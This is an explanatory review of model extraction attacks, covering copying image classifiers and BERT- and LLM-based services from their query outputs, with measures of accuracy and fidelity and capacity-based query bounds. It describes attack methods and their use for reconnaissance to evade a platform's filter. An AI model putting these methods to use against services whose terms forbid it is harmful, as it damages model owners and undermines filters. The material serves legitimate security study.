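# Stealing a trained model through its outputs: the role of model capacity and the proof of ownership

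## How a model can be copied by someone who can only query it

Model extraction means building a working copy of a machine-learning model from its outputs alone. The copier sends inputs to the model, keeps the outputs, and trains a second model to give the same outputs for the same inputs. Researchers have carried out such attacks on image classifiers, recommender systems and large language models. The original is called the victim and the copy the surrogate, though many papers call the original the target and the copy a substitute, student, clone or knockoff.

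A trained model is a function that takes an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and computes an output, such as the class "cat". What it computes depends on its parameters, or weights, which are numbers that the developer's training procedure adjusted on a large set of examples until the outputs were mostly right. These numbers stay fixed after training. A small image classifier has a few million of them, and anyone who has the full list and the architecture (the plan of how the numbers combine) has the model.

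### What the answers give away

Owners who sell access to a model usually keep it on their own servers. A customer sends an input, called a query, through a programming interface and gets an answer back, often for a fee. The answer may be a hard label, which reveals only the chosen class, or a soft label, which gives a probability for every class, such as 0.83 for cat, 0.12 for dog and 0.05 spread over the rest. A chatbot's text is in effect a sequence of hard labels, each a word or word fragment from a vocabulary of many thousands. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) found that the commercial services of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and BigML at the time all returned high-precision probabilities along with the class.

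Those extra digits are worth having. A probability of 0.12 for dog tells the copier roughly how near the picture lies to the victim's border between cats and dogs, and a hard label does not. For the simplest models the leak is total, and the reason is school algebra. Logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no predictions, takes an input x of d numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds a constant β and squeezes the sum into a probability:

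p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + β))

The copier chooses x and sees p. Inverting the logistic function gives ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + β, a linear equation in which only the d weights and β are unknown, so d + 1 well-chosen queries are enough to solve for them. Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average, which would have cost less than ten cents at Google's prices. That cost does not rise with the amount of data the owner paid to collect. When the copier saw only hard labels, their attacks on some other model types needed up to 100 times as many queries as with probabilities.

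The parameters of a deep network are harder to solve for, because there are millions of them and the equations are no longer linear. Instead of recovering the victim's parameters, an attacker usually trains another model to behave similarly.

### Three ways to hold someone else's model

Extraction is one of three ways to end up with a model without permission. A thief can break into the owner's servers or use an insider to take the weight file. A user can also download weights released under a licence and then breach its terms, for instance by selling a product when the licence allows only research. In both cases the result is the owner's model, at the size the owner chose. In extraction, the copier never touches the weights, so the surrogate is a new model whose architecture and size the copier chooses. This freedom is why it makes sense to ask how large a copy has to be, and it makes proving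 that something is a copy much harder.

Side-channel attacks infer a model's architecture or parameters from the power draw, electromagnetic emissions or timing of the machine that runs it, which makes them hard to classify as either theft or extraction. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025), a review of attacks on image classifiers, excludes them because the attacker needs quite different capabilities, and that choice seems right. The review also says that current law protects models as trade secrets, so an owner whose model leaks can no longer defend it legally. This is a passing comment in a security paper and is too sweeping, since trade-secret law generally does give remedies against whoever took the secret, but it helps explain why owners worry.

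### The attack in four stages

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes, such as airplanes, cats, frogs and trucks. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) trained a ResNet-34, a common image network with about 21 million parameters, on CIFAR-10. It classified 93.6% of the test images correctly. They then tried to copy this model with access only to its hard labels.

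The copier first needs inputs. Here that meant up to 45,000 images, slightly fewer than the 50,000 in CIFAR-10's training set.

The copier then sends each image to the victim and stores it with the label that comes back. The number of queries the copier can afford is the query budget. At the minimum price Google set in 2016, 50 cents per thousand, 45,000 labels would cost $22.50.

Then the copier trains the surrogate. The victim's architecture is normally secret, so the copier picks one that suits the task. In this case it was a ResNet-18, a shallower relative of the victim, and it started from weights that had already learned from ImageNet, a public collection of over a million photographs. Training adjusts the weights to shrink a quantity called the cross-entropy loss:

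L = −Σ pₖ log qₖ

where pₖ is the victim's probability for class k, qₖ is the surrogate's, and the sum runs over all classes. With a hard label, p is 1 for the victim's choice and 0 elsewhere, so all that counts is how much probability the surrogate puts on that choice. With soft labels the loss reaches its minimum only when the surrogate reproduces the whole set of probabilities.

A surrogate is usually scored on accuracy, the share of test inputs it gets right, and fidelity, the share on which it gives the victim's answer, right or wrong. With all 45,000 CIFAR-10 images as queries, the surrogate reached 95.3% accuracy, which is higher than the victim's. The surrogate had been pretrained on ImageNet, unlike the victim, and the queries came from the victim's own training data, where its labels were presumably almost all correct. So part of the surrogate's accuracy came from pretraining and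 correct labels, and would have been there without the victim.

A real copier often lacks the victim's test data and has to judge the copy on images held back from its own training data, which can be badly misleading. One surrogate that Oliynyk and colleagues trained on computer-generated pictures agreed with the victim on 93% of the held-back generated pictures but on only 77% of the real test photographs. With training photographs harder than CIFAR-10's, the copier's check instead underestimated agreement, giving 78% when agreement on the real test was 90%.

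### Which inputs to send

Researchers sort the copier's data into four kinds. Original data is the victim's own training set or, in looser use, other samples from the same source. Same-domain data has similar content but comes from a different source. Unrelated data has nothing to do with the victim's task, and synthetic data is generated by an algorithm. These categories aren't always distinct. As Oliynyk and colleagues point out in *I Stolenly Swear*, some attacks called "data-free" rely on an image generator that was trained on real photographs.

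The ranking in the CIFAR-10 example is what most people would guess. The same-domain images came from CINIC-10, another collection with the same ten classes, and the synthetic images came from the image generator Stable Diffusion. The figures are the ResNet-18 surrogate's fidelity to the ResNet-34 victim on the real test images.

| Inputs | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 45,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
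| Original (CIFAR-10) | 82.5% | 91.0% | 93.4% |
| Same domain (CINIC-10) | 71.5% | 84.7% | 89.6% |
| Synthetic | 66.3% | 73.4% | 77.3% |

At the full budget, the copier loses about four points by using photographs from elsewhere. These are also easy to collect for an everyday task like this one, so they are probably the realistic case. Yet of the 44 earlier papers that Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed for *Attackers Can Do Better*, only 18% used them, while 49% used unrelated images.

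Unrelated images can work surprisingly well as queries. *Knockoff Nets* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2018) assumes a copier who knows neither the victim's training data nor what its classes mean, and who sends it photographs from large public collections. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (Atli, Szyller and colleagues, 2019) repeats the attack with 100,000 ImageNet pictures and soft labels. The surrogate of a traffic-sign classifier reached 94.8% accuracy, compared with the victim's 98.1%. The surrogate of a model that grades eye disease from retina scans did much worse, reaching 53.5% to the victim's 71.1%. When the queries were retina scans instead, surrogates of the other classifiers reached only 3.9% to 41.9%. Unrelated queries therefore probably have to be varied enough to get the victim to predict all of its classes.

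Atli and colleagues also tried the attack with hard labels. Compared with soft labels, the surrogate's accuracy fell from 54.8% to 18.0% for a classifier of 200 bird species, but only from 92.4% to 91.6% for a classifier of 43 traffic signs. The soft-label scores here do not match those of the main experiment, so only the drops are informative. They attribute the difference to the number of classes and call the loss "low or zero" for victims with fewer of them. Their CIFAR-10 result does not quite fit this explanation, since accuracy dropped from 71.1% to 53.6% with only ten classes. Hard labels clearly hurt a copier who sends off-topic images, but they did much less to stop the copier in the table above, who had only hard labels and still reached about 90% with same-domain photographs.

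Another drawback of off-topic queries is that an owner can spot them. A filter built by Atli and colleagues caught at least 93% of the ImageNet queries for four of their five victim models. But a copier who sends on-topic images looks like any other customer, and Atli and colleagues concluded that no filter of this type would help against one. This is why there is interest in watermarks, signals that an owner plants to recognise a copy afterwards.

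Synthetic inputs are useful to a copier who has almost no data. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) drew 100 digits by hand, had the victim model label them, and trained a rough surrogate on the result. From each image they then made a new one by changing every pixel slightly in the direction that changed the surrogate's score for the victim's label. They had the victim label the new images, retrained the surrogate, and repeated the process. Each round doubled the set, which reached 6,400 images after six rounds. Images of random noise had not worked at all. The final surrogate classified 67% of the test digits correctly, compared with about 95% for the victim.

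### Distillation, with and without permission

Engineers had been training models on other models' outputs before anyone called it theft. They call it distillation, and they use it mainly for compression: a large "teacher" model labels data, a small "student" learns from the labels, and the student is cheaper to run. The owner of the teacher usually has more to work with than a copier does. Orekondy and colleagues write the standard distillation loss as a sum of two parts:

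L = λ₁ · CE(true label, student) + λ₂ · CE(softened teacher, softened student)

CE is the cross-entropy defined earlier, and λ₁ and λ₂ weight the two parts. "Softened" means that the developer divides the model's raw scores, or logits, by a temperature τ before turning them into probabilities. A τ above 1 flattens the probabilities, so that differences among the unlikely classes count for more. The copier in *Knockoff Nets* has neither the true labels nor the logits, so only the second part remains, with τ at 1. This is the loss in the four-stage attack. More generally, Oliynyk and colleagues state that a distillation method can be used for model stealing if the student needs only the teacher's outputs and the teacher has finished training before the student begins.

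The computation is the same whether the copying is lawful or unlawful. A company that distils its own large model into a small one is doing ordinary engineering, as is a customer whose contract allows training on the outputs. A customer who runs the same script on a service whose terms forbid it is in breach of contract. Whether a court would find anything more serious than a breach depends on the country and the facts.

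### From rented classifiers to language models

Learning theorists had long studied how to reconstruct a function from its outputs. In 2016, Tramèr and colleagues applied this idea to commercial services. They trained models in their own Amazon and BigML accounts, then used between 650 and 4,013 queries to build copies that agreed with the originals on every input tested. Papernot and colleagues used a copy to carry out a further attack. It helped them alter images of digits so that the original model, hosted by the company MetaMind, misread 84% of them. *Knockoff Nets* extended copying to larger image networks and produced a reasonable copy of a popular image-analysis service for as little as $30.

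Researchers next turned to language models. In *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, Krishna, Tomar and Parikh (2019) copied services built on BERT, an early pretrained language model, for a few hundred dollars in queries, and the copies performed only slightly worse than the originals. Their queries could be random sequences of words, with some adjustments for each task. Noise had failed on Papernot's digits, but Krishna and colleagues say their attack was feasible because both the victim and the copy started from a pretrained language model. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites work that reproduced performance like that of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 with minimal resources, and in 2026 AI companies alleged copying on a mass scale. The method has changed less than the targets, and *Model Stealing Through the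 Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) still describes the standard setting as querying the victim on an auxiliary dataset, collecting the outputs and training on them.

The size of the surrogate has changed, and it is not obvious how small it can be. If it has to be as large as the victim, only someone who can afford to train and run a model of that size can steal one. Early work tended to favor large surrogates. More than ten of the studies that Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed in *Attackers Can Do Better* had examined the choice of surrogate architecture, and most concluded that it should be at least as complex as the victim's, though a few found that more complex surrogates did worse. Papernot and colleagues thought the choice had limited impact, but in their own tests the share of altered digits that fooled the victim ranged from 43% to 76% depending on the surrogate. Recent attacks on language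 models use surrogates far smaller than their victims.

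## What counts as a successful copy

Whether a small copy of a model is good enough depends on what the copier wants it for. A company that wants to undercut a photo-tagging service needs a model that tags photos correctly, and doesn't need it to reproduce the original's mistakes. Someone who wants to get a banned picture past a platform's filter needs a copy that makes the same mistakes as the filter, so that they can find a picture that gets past the copy and expect it to get past the original. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, called the first motive theft and the second reconnaissance.

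### Four measures

Write f(x) for the victim's answer to an input x, g(x) for the surrogate's answer and y for the true one. The symbol 1[...] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't. Over N test inputs:

accuracy = (1/N) Σ 1[g(xᵢ) = yᵢ]

fidelity = (1/N) Σ 1[g(xᵢ) = f(xᵢ)]

Fidelity is the share of test inputs on which the surrogate gives the same answer as the victim. A copier can therefore measure it without knowing the true answers, by querying the victim once per test input. The result depends on which inputs the copier tests. A surrogate may agree with the victim on ordinary photographs but disagree on the doctored ones that matter to someone trying to evade a filter.

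Matching the chosen class is also a fairly coarse test. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, add a finer one, the average Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a single input, this is Σ pₖ ln(pₖ / qₖ), where pₖ and qₖ are the victim's and surrogate's probabilities for class k. It is zero only when all the probabilities match. The probabilities matter for membership inference, an attack that uses a model's confidence to infer whether a particular person's record was in its training data.

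A copy g is functionally equivalent to the original model f if g(x) = f(x) for every possible input, including random noise. No finite test can establish this. Jagielski and colleagues proved that the check is NP-hard even for someone who has the weights of both networks, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. Functionally equivalent networks can also have different weights. In a common type of network, doubling the weights that lead into a unit and halving those that lead out leaves every output unchanged, so no one can tell from the outputs alone which version the owner has.

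Transferability concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a model misclassifies them. The copier makes M of them, each of which changes the surrogate's answer, and counts how many also change the victim's:

transferability = (1/M) Σ 1[f(x′ⱼ) ≠ f(xⱼ)]

Here x′ⱼ is the altered version of xⱼ. An example of this measure is the 84% of digits that Papernot's team got MetaMind's model to misread. These figures are hard to compare across papers because larger alterations transfer more easily. Among 12 papers that Oliynyk and colleagues tabulated in *I Stolenly Swear*, the largest permitted alteration ranged from 0.01 to 0.9.

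The rival company wants accuracy, which Jagielski and colleagues rank as the easiest goal. The attacker wants fidelity or transferability, and functional equivalence would provide both in full. Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020) use the same division in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* and study a copier who wants fidelity. Their victim models predict outcomes such as credit default and return a similar case with the opposite outcome to explain each decision. The two cases lie on opposite sides of the victim's decision boundary, so they give the copier a lot of information about where it is.

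Researchers often don't report the measure a reader needs. Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed 47 papers on copying image classifiers and found that accuracy, fidelity and transferability were each missing from some of them. They recommend reporting the copy's accuracy and fidelity, along with the victim model's accuracy.

### How a better model can be a worse copy

Accuracy and fidelity are linked by simple arithmetic. Let a be the victim's accuracy, and split the test inputs into those the victim gets right, a share a, and those it gets wrong, a share 1 − a. Let c be the surrogate's rate of agreement on the inputs the victim gets right, and w its rate of agreement on the victim's mistakes, where agreement means giving the same wrong answer. Adding up the two groups gives

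fidelity = a·c + (1 − a)·w

Suppose a victim gets 900 of 1,000 test inputs right, and two copiers produce surrogates A and B. These numbers are constructed.

| | Surrogate A | Surrogate B |
|---|---|---|
| Victim right (900 inputs), surrogate agrees | 864 (c = 0.96) | 873 (c = 0.97) |
| Victim wrong (100 inputs), same wrong answer | 60 (w = 0.60) | 20 (w = 0.20) |
| Victim wrong, surrogate right | 25 | 70 |
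| Victim wrong, a different wrong answer | 15 | 10 |
| Fidelity | 92.4% | 89.3% |
| Accuracy | 88.9% | 94.3% |

B is more accurate than the victim model it was copied from, but it is less faithful to the victim than A is. The rival company would choose B, and the person trying to evade the filter would choose A.

If r is the share of the victim's mistakes that the surrogate corrects, then the surrogate's accuracy is a·c + (1 − a)·r, and subtracting gives

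fidelity − accuracy = (1 − a)(w − r)

So a surrogate's fidelity is lower than its accuracy exactly when it corrects more of the victim's mistakes than it repeats. This happened in the CIFAR-10 attack described earlier, where the surrogate reached 95.3% accuracy but 93.4% fidelity. Stanton and colleagues point out that a student can be more accurate than its teacher only if it sometimes disagrees with it. They trained a network on the answers of another network with the same architecture, using CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. As they added computer-generated pictures to the training set, the student's fidelity rose and its accuracy fell.

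The formula also shows why high fidelity is weak evidence of copying. When the victim is right 90% of the time, w can change fidelity by at most ten points, and the rest is agreement on correct answers, which any good model would show. If the surrogate's accuracy is s, the two models must agree on between a + s − 1 and 1 − |a − s| of the inputs. Stanton and colleagues give the example of three models trained independently, with accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The 75% model agrees with the 95% model on at least 70% of inputs, while the 55% model agrees with it on at most 60%.

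Matching errors are stronger evidence of copying when the task has more possible answers. On a yes-or-no task, there is only one wrong answer, so a surrogate and victim that are both wrong must agree. On a task with 1,000 classes, giving the same wrong answer is much less likely to be a coincidence.

### The 93.4% limit

Training involves chance because the weights start at random values, the examples arrive in random order, and graphics processors can round slightly differently from run to run. Jagielski and colleagues tried to measure how much this randomness reduces a copy's fidelity when the copier has the victim's exact training data and all its training settings.

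In one experiment, researchers used Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing in ten classes, on which their models reached about 90% accuracy. They had the victim label the data, trained a surrogate on it ten times, and measured how often the surrogate agreed with the victim. The two agreed on 93.4% of test pictures, 67.1% of adversarial examples, and 60.2% of random noise inputs. Reusing the victim's starting weights and order of examples raised agreement on the test pictures only to 93.7%. With those fixed, only the processor's rounding still varied, so small numerical differences were enough to produce a noticeably different model.

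Jagielski and colleagues took this as an inherent limit on copying by training, and it became a reason to compute a victim's parameters directly instead. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (Foerster, Mullins and colleagues, 2024) still cites 93.4% as the maximum fidelity reached in that study. But that 2019 figure comes from one dataset and one training recipe, and other experiments have exceeded it. In the same study, a surrogate of a model that reads house numbers reached 97.6% fidelity with 4,000 queries, though the victim was 97.4% accurate, so any accurate surrogate would agree with it on most inputs.

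Stanton and colleagues provide a better counterexample. They trained a small network on only 200 handwritten digits, and it got about 15% of test digits wrong. They then trained an identical network on its answers to several hundred thousand other characters. The two agreed on over 99% of test digits, so the surrogate must have repeated more than nine in ten of the victim's mistakes. With a larger network on CIFAR-100, agreement was far below 99%, even though victim and surrogate again had the same architecture. High fidelity can therefore be hard to reach, but how hard depends on the task, the network and the amount of data, and 93.4% shouldn't be quoted as a general ceiling.

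### The victim as a labelling service

A surrogate with high accuracy looks like stolen goods. Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, dispute this for copiers who want accuracy, and conclude that the practical threat is often exaggerated. Their argument has three premises:

1. Copying succeeds only if it costs less than building an equally accurate model from scratch.
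2. With an affordable number of queries, it works well only if the copier already has inputs like those the owner trained on.
3. On such inputs, the victim's answers teach a surrogate no more than the true labels would.

If all three hold, the copier gets nothing from the victim except labels, and might buy those elsewhere for a similar price.

The premise about cost is reasonable for a rival company. Shafran and colleagues calculate each side's cost by multiplying the number of inputs by the combined price of collecting and labelling one input. They estimate that human labels for the 60,000 images of CIFAR-10 would cost $2,000 to $2,400. One attack uses no real images and needs 20 million queries, so it saves money only if each query costs less than $0.00012. A copier who already has 3,000 suitable images breaks even at 80 cents per query.

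There is good evidence that suitable inputs matter. A surrogate built using only 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images reached 79.2% accuracy, compared with the victim's 95.5%. With half of the images, accuracy rose to 92.1%, and adding off-topic or random images to the queries then raised it by at most 1.4 points. But Shafran and colleagues themselves treat collecting CIFAR-10-style photographs as practically free.

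To test whether the victim's answers are better training data than true labels, the same surrogate was trained on the victim's probabilities (soft labels), its predicted classes (hard labels) and the true labels. The surrogates reached nearly equal accuracy and learned at about the same speed. However, the inputs came from the victim's own training set, where its hard labels are presumably almost all correct and its probabilities close to 0 or 1. The three kinds of label would then be nearly identical, so the test could hardly have shown a difference.

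Jagielski and colleagues had already run a fairer comparison. Their victim model had 193 million parameters and was trained on a billion Instagram pictures that the copier could not get. The copier trained a surrogate on public ImageNet photographs, using either the victim's answers or ImageNet's labels. Top-five accuracy counts an answer as right if the true class is among the surrogate's five most probable. With a tenth of the photographs, the larger of their two surrogates reached a top-five accuracy of 84.8% when trained on the victim's answers and 83.5% when trained on ImageNet's labels. With all the photographs, it reached 94.3% and 93.7%. The gains are small but appear in every comparison, and paying a firm to label the photographs would not have produced them.

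Shafran and colleagues allow for some exceptions. Soft labels help a copier who has little suitable data. With 1% of the training images and random noise for the remaining queries, the surrogate reached 47.2% with soft labels and 26.4% with hard ones. With 10% of the images, the gap shrank to about one percentage point. They also note that some labels, such as medical ones, are expensive to get elsewhere.

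The larger problem with the argument is the price comparison. At Google's 2016 minimum price, 60,000 labels from a victim would cost $30, compared with $2,400 for human labels. Calling the victim a labelling service doesn't make the copying harmless if its labels are that much cheaper than the alternatives. The argument does establish that someone who copies an ordinary classifier mostly saves the cost of labelling, and that the surrogate's accuracy alone doesn't measure what they took.

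The argument also doesn't apply to reconnaissance, which Shafran and colleagues exclude from their study. An attacker who wants to exploit the victim model's mistakes can't use a labelling firm instead of the model's outputs, because true labels contain no information about which mistakes the model makes.

### What to compare a copy with

Showing that a copier took something from a victim requires more than the surrogate's score. The victim's accuracy on the same test inputs shows how much there was to take. The surrogate's score before any queries shows what it could already do, which matters now that most copiers start from a pretrained model. The most informative comparison is with the same surrogate trained on the same inputs but with true labels, or labels from another lawful source, because only the difference between the two surrogates' scores is due to the victim's answers.

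Fidelity also needs a control, because accurate models tend to agree even when neither is a copy of the other. In the ImageNet experiment with all the photographs, the surrogate trained on the victim's answers had a top-five fidelity of 96.2%. The one trained on ImageNet's labels, without querying the victim, had 95.1%. Using the victim's answers added only 1.1 points, so the 96.2% figure alone overstates how much the surrogate gained from copying.

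As a stricter control, Stanton and colleagues train a second student by the same procedure on the answers of another independently trained teacher, then measure how often it agrees with the original teacher. Suppose a surrogate agrees with its victim, the original teacher, on 91% of inputs. If the control student agrees with the victim on 90%, the surrogate's agreement mostly reflects that it and the victim are both good models. If the control student agrees on only 80%, the surrogate has learned something specific to the victim.

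### Generated text

Two language models rarely answer a question in exactly the same words, so researchers measure the fidelity of the final answer separately from that of the surrounding text. Where the task has a definite final answer, as in a school maths problem, the formulas above apply to that answer. For the rest of the text, researchers use similarity scores. BLEU counts the short word sequences that two texts share. BERTScore compares numerical representations of the words, so a synonym counts as a partial match.

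A copy can produce text similar to the victim's without solving the same tasks, and vice versa. "The trip takes 3 hours, so the train arrives at 5" and "The trip takes 4 hours, so the train arrives at 6" are nearly identical by either similarity score, but at most one is right. Two correct solutions may have few phrases in common. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared six attacks in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* and found that one of the surrogates with the highest task accuracy had the lowest text similarity to the victim.

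Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, correlated small language models' performance on maths problems with the BLEU similarity between their written reasoning and that of the larger models they were distilled from. The correlation was not statistically significant on any of the six problem sets, and on two it was 0.01. The paper is inconsistent about whether "performance" means a small model's score or its improvement through distillation, which weakens this evidence.

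Their comparison with ordinary training is more useful here because it supplies the missing baseline. They also trained the same students without a teacher, on the answers that came with the datasets. Only one of their three distillation methods could work for a copier who sees only text, because the other two need the teacher's probabilities. That method beat ordinary training on maths and commonsense questions but did no better on open-ended instructions.

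The labelling argument applies only partly to text. Ramesh and colleagues had datasets that already included the answers, but nobody has written good answers to most of the requests a copier would send. A person can label a photograph in seconds but may need an hour to write a good answer to an open-ended request. A copier who uses a chatbot only to label data may therefore still be taking most of what makes it valuable.

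## What model capacity means

A surrogate model's capacity is the range of functions it can represent and learn. Papers on extraction mostly report its parameter count instead, which is easy to look up. But two networks with the same parameter count can differ a lot in what they can represent, and even more in what they learn from a few thousand of the victim model's outputs.

### Size, shape and starting point

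The developer fixes the parameter count by choosing an architecture, and training doesn't change it. The same number of parameters can go into a few wide layers or many narrow ones, where width is the number of units in a layer and depth is the number of layers. For some functions, this choice greatly affects how large the network must be. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) cites a result by Telgarsky about networks of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. To approximate some networks with L layers and roughly L units, a network with only about L^(1/3) layers needs at least about 2^(L^(1/3)) units. A shallow surrogate of such a victim would have to be exponentially larger. These networks are special constructions, and a classifier trained on photographs may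 not resemble them.

Architecture matters too. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position in an image, so what it learns about an ear in one corner also applies in the others. A fully connected network of the same size has to learn from examples what an ear looks like in each position, so it usually needs more of them.

The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, directly measures the range of functions in a family of yes-or-no classifiers, such as all those that one architecture can compute with different weights. It is the largest number m for which the family can label some set of m inputs in all 2^m possible ways. Straight lines in a plane can split three suitably placed points in all eight ways, but can't split any four points in all sixteen, so their VC dimension is 3. A trained model is a single function, so the VC dimension is a useful measure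 only of its architecture, which can have far more capacity than that function requires.

None of these quantities depends on the weights from which training starts. A pretrained network and a randomly initialised one of the same design have the same VC dimension, as long as the copier lets all the weights change. Yet the pretrained one may need far fewer answers, because it already detects useful features such as edges, fur or wheels.

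Capacity is also different from capability, which is how well a trained model does a task. Training raises a network's capability without changing its parameter count. Watermark researchers use "capacity" to mean the number of bits a watermark can carry. A 20-bit watermark can distinguish about a million customers, whatever the size of the model. "Parameters" can also refer to training settings. In *From Model Parameters to Data Quality*, Yan, Li and Mo (2026) study how a model's "intrinsic parameters" affect extraction, by which they mean the batch size, learning rate and optimiser.

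### Three sources of disagreement

A surrogate that disagrees with its victim on 12% of new inputs may be too small to represent the victim's function, it may have been trained on too few of the victim's answers, or training may have failed to find good weights. *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning* (Bottou and Bousquet, 2007) separates these causes for machine learning in general, and its method also applies to extraction if the victim's answer replaces the true one as the target.

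Write D(g) for the share of inputs on which a surrogate g disagrees with the victim. Of all the functions the surrogate's architecture can compute, let g* be the one with the lowest D, and let gₙ be the one that best fits the n answers the copier has collected. Let g̃ be the one that training actually produces. Then

D(g̃) = D(g*) + [D(gₙ) − D(g*)] + [D(g̃) − D(gₙ)]

The first term is the approximation error, the second the estimation error and the third the optimisation error. If the three values of D are 2%, 7% and 12%, the errors are 2, 5 and 5 percentage points. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still organises the theory of neural networks around these three terms, but states the split as an upper bound.

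Adding capacity lowers the approximation error or leaves it unchanged, provided the larger family contains the smaller one. This error is zero once the surrogate's architecture can express the victim's function. The estimation error tends to rise, because more functions fit the same n answers but differ on other inputs. Bottou and Bousquet don't say whether the optimisation error generally rises or falls.

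*Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (2026) gives a simple picture of approximation error by treating the teacher as a linear rule with d weights and the student as one confined to an s-dimensional subspace of them. The student can learn the projection of the teacher's weights onto that subspace but cannot recover the rest, however many queries it makes. Real networks are not linear, so this is more an analogy than a model of extraction.

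*How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) gives an example with real networks. It distils large models into smaller students, which learn to identify the origin of sprays of particles in a collider. With one of the teachers, distillation clearly brought students with about 16,000 parameters or more closer to the teacher's probabilities, but a student with 1,000 parameters ended up no closer than the same network trained without a teacher. Lack of capacity is the natural explanation, although very small networks can also be hard to train.

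Stanton and colleagues isolated the optimisation error by training a ResNet-20 to imitate another ResNet-20 on CIFAR-100. The approximation error was zero because the teacher's own weights were a perfect solution, and estimation error played no part because they measured agreement on the training images themselves. The two networks agreed on only 79% of the images after 300 passes through the data and 83% after 5,000. Training reached nearly 100% agreement when the student started from a blend of 37.5% teacher weights and 62.5% random ones, but not when the teacher's share was 25%.

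Cho and Hariharan (2019), in *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation*, found that small students imitated the largest teachers worst, and they blamed mismatched capacity. That may be right, but a student with enough capacity can fail in the same way. Stanton and colleagues also enlarged the student when the teacher was a group of several networks, and fidelity hardly changed. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) likewise found that students the same size as their teacher never reached 100% agreement with it.

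A copier can partly diagnose the problem by comparing how often the surrogate agrees with the victim on the queries and on new inputs. If it agrees on the queries but not on new inputs, more queries should help. If it doesn't agree even on the queries, the copier can try longer training or a different optimiser, and then a larger surrogate. If the larger surrogate does better, that doesn't prove the smaller one lacked capacity, because the larger one may be easier to train.

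### Query bounds from the VC dimension

Learning theory turns capacity into a number of examples. For networks of ReLU units, or of other units whose output is made of straight-line pieces, Bartlett and colleagues proved nearly matching bounds on the largest VC dimension d that a network with W parameters and L layers can have:

c·W·L·log(W/L) ≤ d ≤ C·W·L·log W

Here c and C are constants. The dimension therefore grows slightly faster than the parameter count and also grows with depth. Parameters near the input raise the upper bound more than parameters near the output.

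To get from there to queries, assume that some surrogate in the family fits every answer the victim gave. Bottou and Bousquet show, for families that are linear in their d parameters, that the error of a surrogate fitting all n answers is then at most about (d/n)·log(n/d), times a constant. The standard bound for other families has the same form, with the VC dimension as d. Setting this equal to a tolerated disagreement ε and solving for n gives roughly

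n ≈ (d/ε)·ln(1/ε)

or, with the upper bound on d put in, n ≈ C·(W·L·log W/ε)·ln(1/ε).

Take a yes-or-no classifier with ten hidden layers of 707 ReLU units each and 707 inputs, which comes to about five million parameters. Bartlett and colleagues also give a version of their upper bound with explicit constants, and for this network it works out at about 740 million. If the copier tolerates 10% disagreement, and the unknown constant in the query formula is taken as 1, the formula gives

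n ≈ (740,000,000 / 0.1) × 2.3 ≈ 17 billion queries.

The CIFAR-10 copier described earlier needed 45,000 queries to reach 93.4% fidelity, with a surrogate more than twice this size and ten classes instead of two. The formula overestimates the number of queries by a factor of several hundred thousand.

Loose constants explain only a little of this. The same paper shows how to build a network with five million parameters and eight layers whose VC dimension is at least 64 million, so networks of this size can have enormous capacity. The larger cause is that the guarantee covers every victim the architecture could express, on any distribution of inputs, and every surrogate that fits the answers, including the worst. A real copier faces one victim, trained on natural photographs, and uses a training method that tends to find smooth functions first.

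The 17 billion is therefore a number of queries that would be enough in the worst case, so an owner whose service answers fewer can't assume the model is safe. A surrogate with twice the parameters doesn't necessarily need twice the queries, either. The theory does imply that some victims of this size would require a huge number of random examples, but an owner can't tell from it whether theirs is one of them. The gap shows that counting capacity this way isn't very informative about ordinary classifiers, not that capacity is irrelevant. Jiao and colleagues review newer bounds that limit the size of the weights instead of their number. These can stay meaningful however wide the network is, which fits practice better.

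### Three test cases

A victim with a billion parameters might learn only a linear rule that adds up 3,072 weighted pixel values and answers "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold. A linear surrogate with 3,073 parameters can copy this rule exactly. In both attacks below, the number of queries doesn't depend on the victim's billion parameters. If the victim returns probabilities, the equation-solving attack from 2016 needs 3,073 queries. If it returns only labels, *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2018) gives a number of queries of order d·log(1/ε) for a copier who can construct any input, where d is now the number of inputs to the rule. Reducing the disagreement ε from 10% to 1% then only doubles the number of queries, while the formula for random examples gives a twentyfold increase.

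The copier may not know that the rule is linear, and the rule may be linear only on realistic images. Shafran and colleagues illustrate this with a boundary that is straight where the real data lie. Copying that straight part takes one parameter and, by their count, two points. If the boundary bends outside that region and the copier can't tell which region matters, copying it takes five parameters and six points. With further bends, it takes nine parameters and ten points. The capacity a copy needs therefore depends on which inputs it has to get right.

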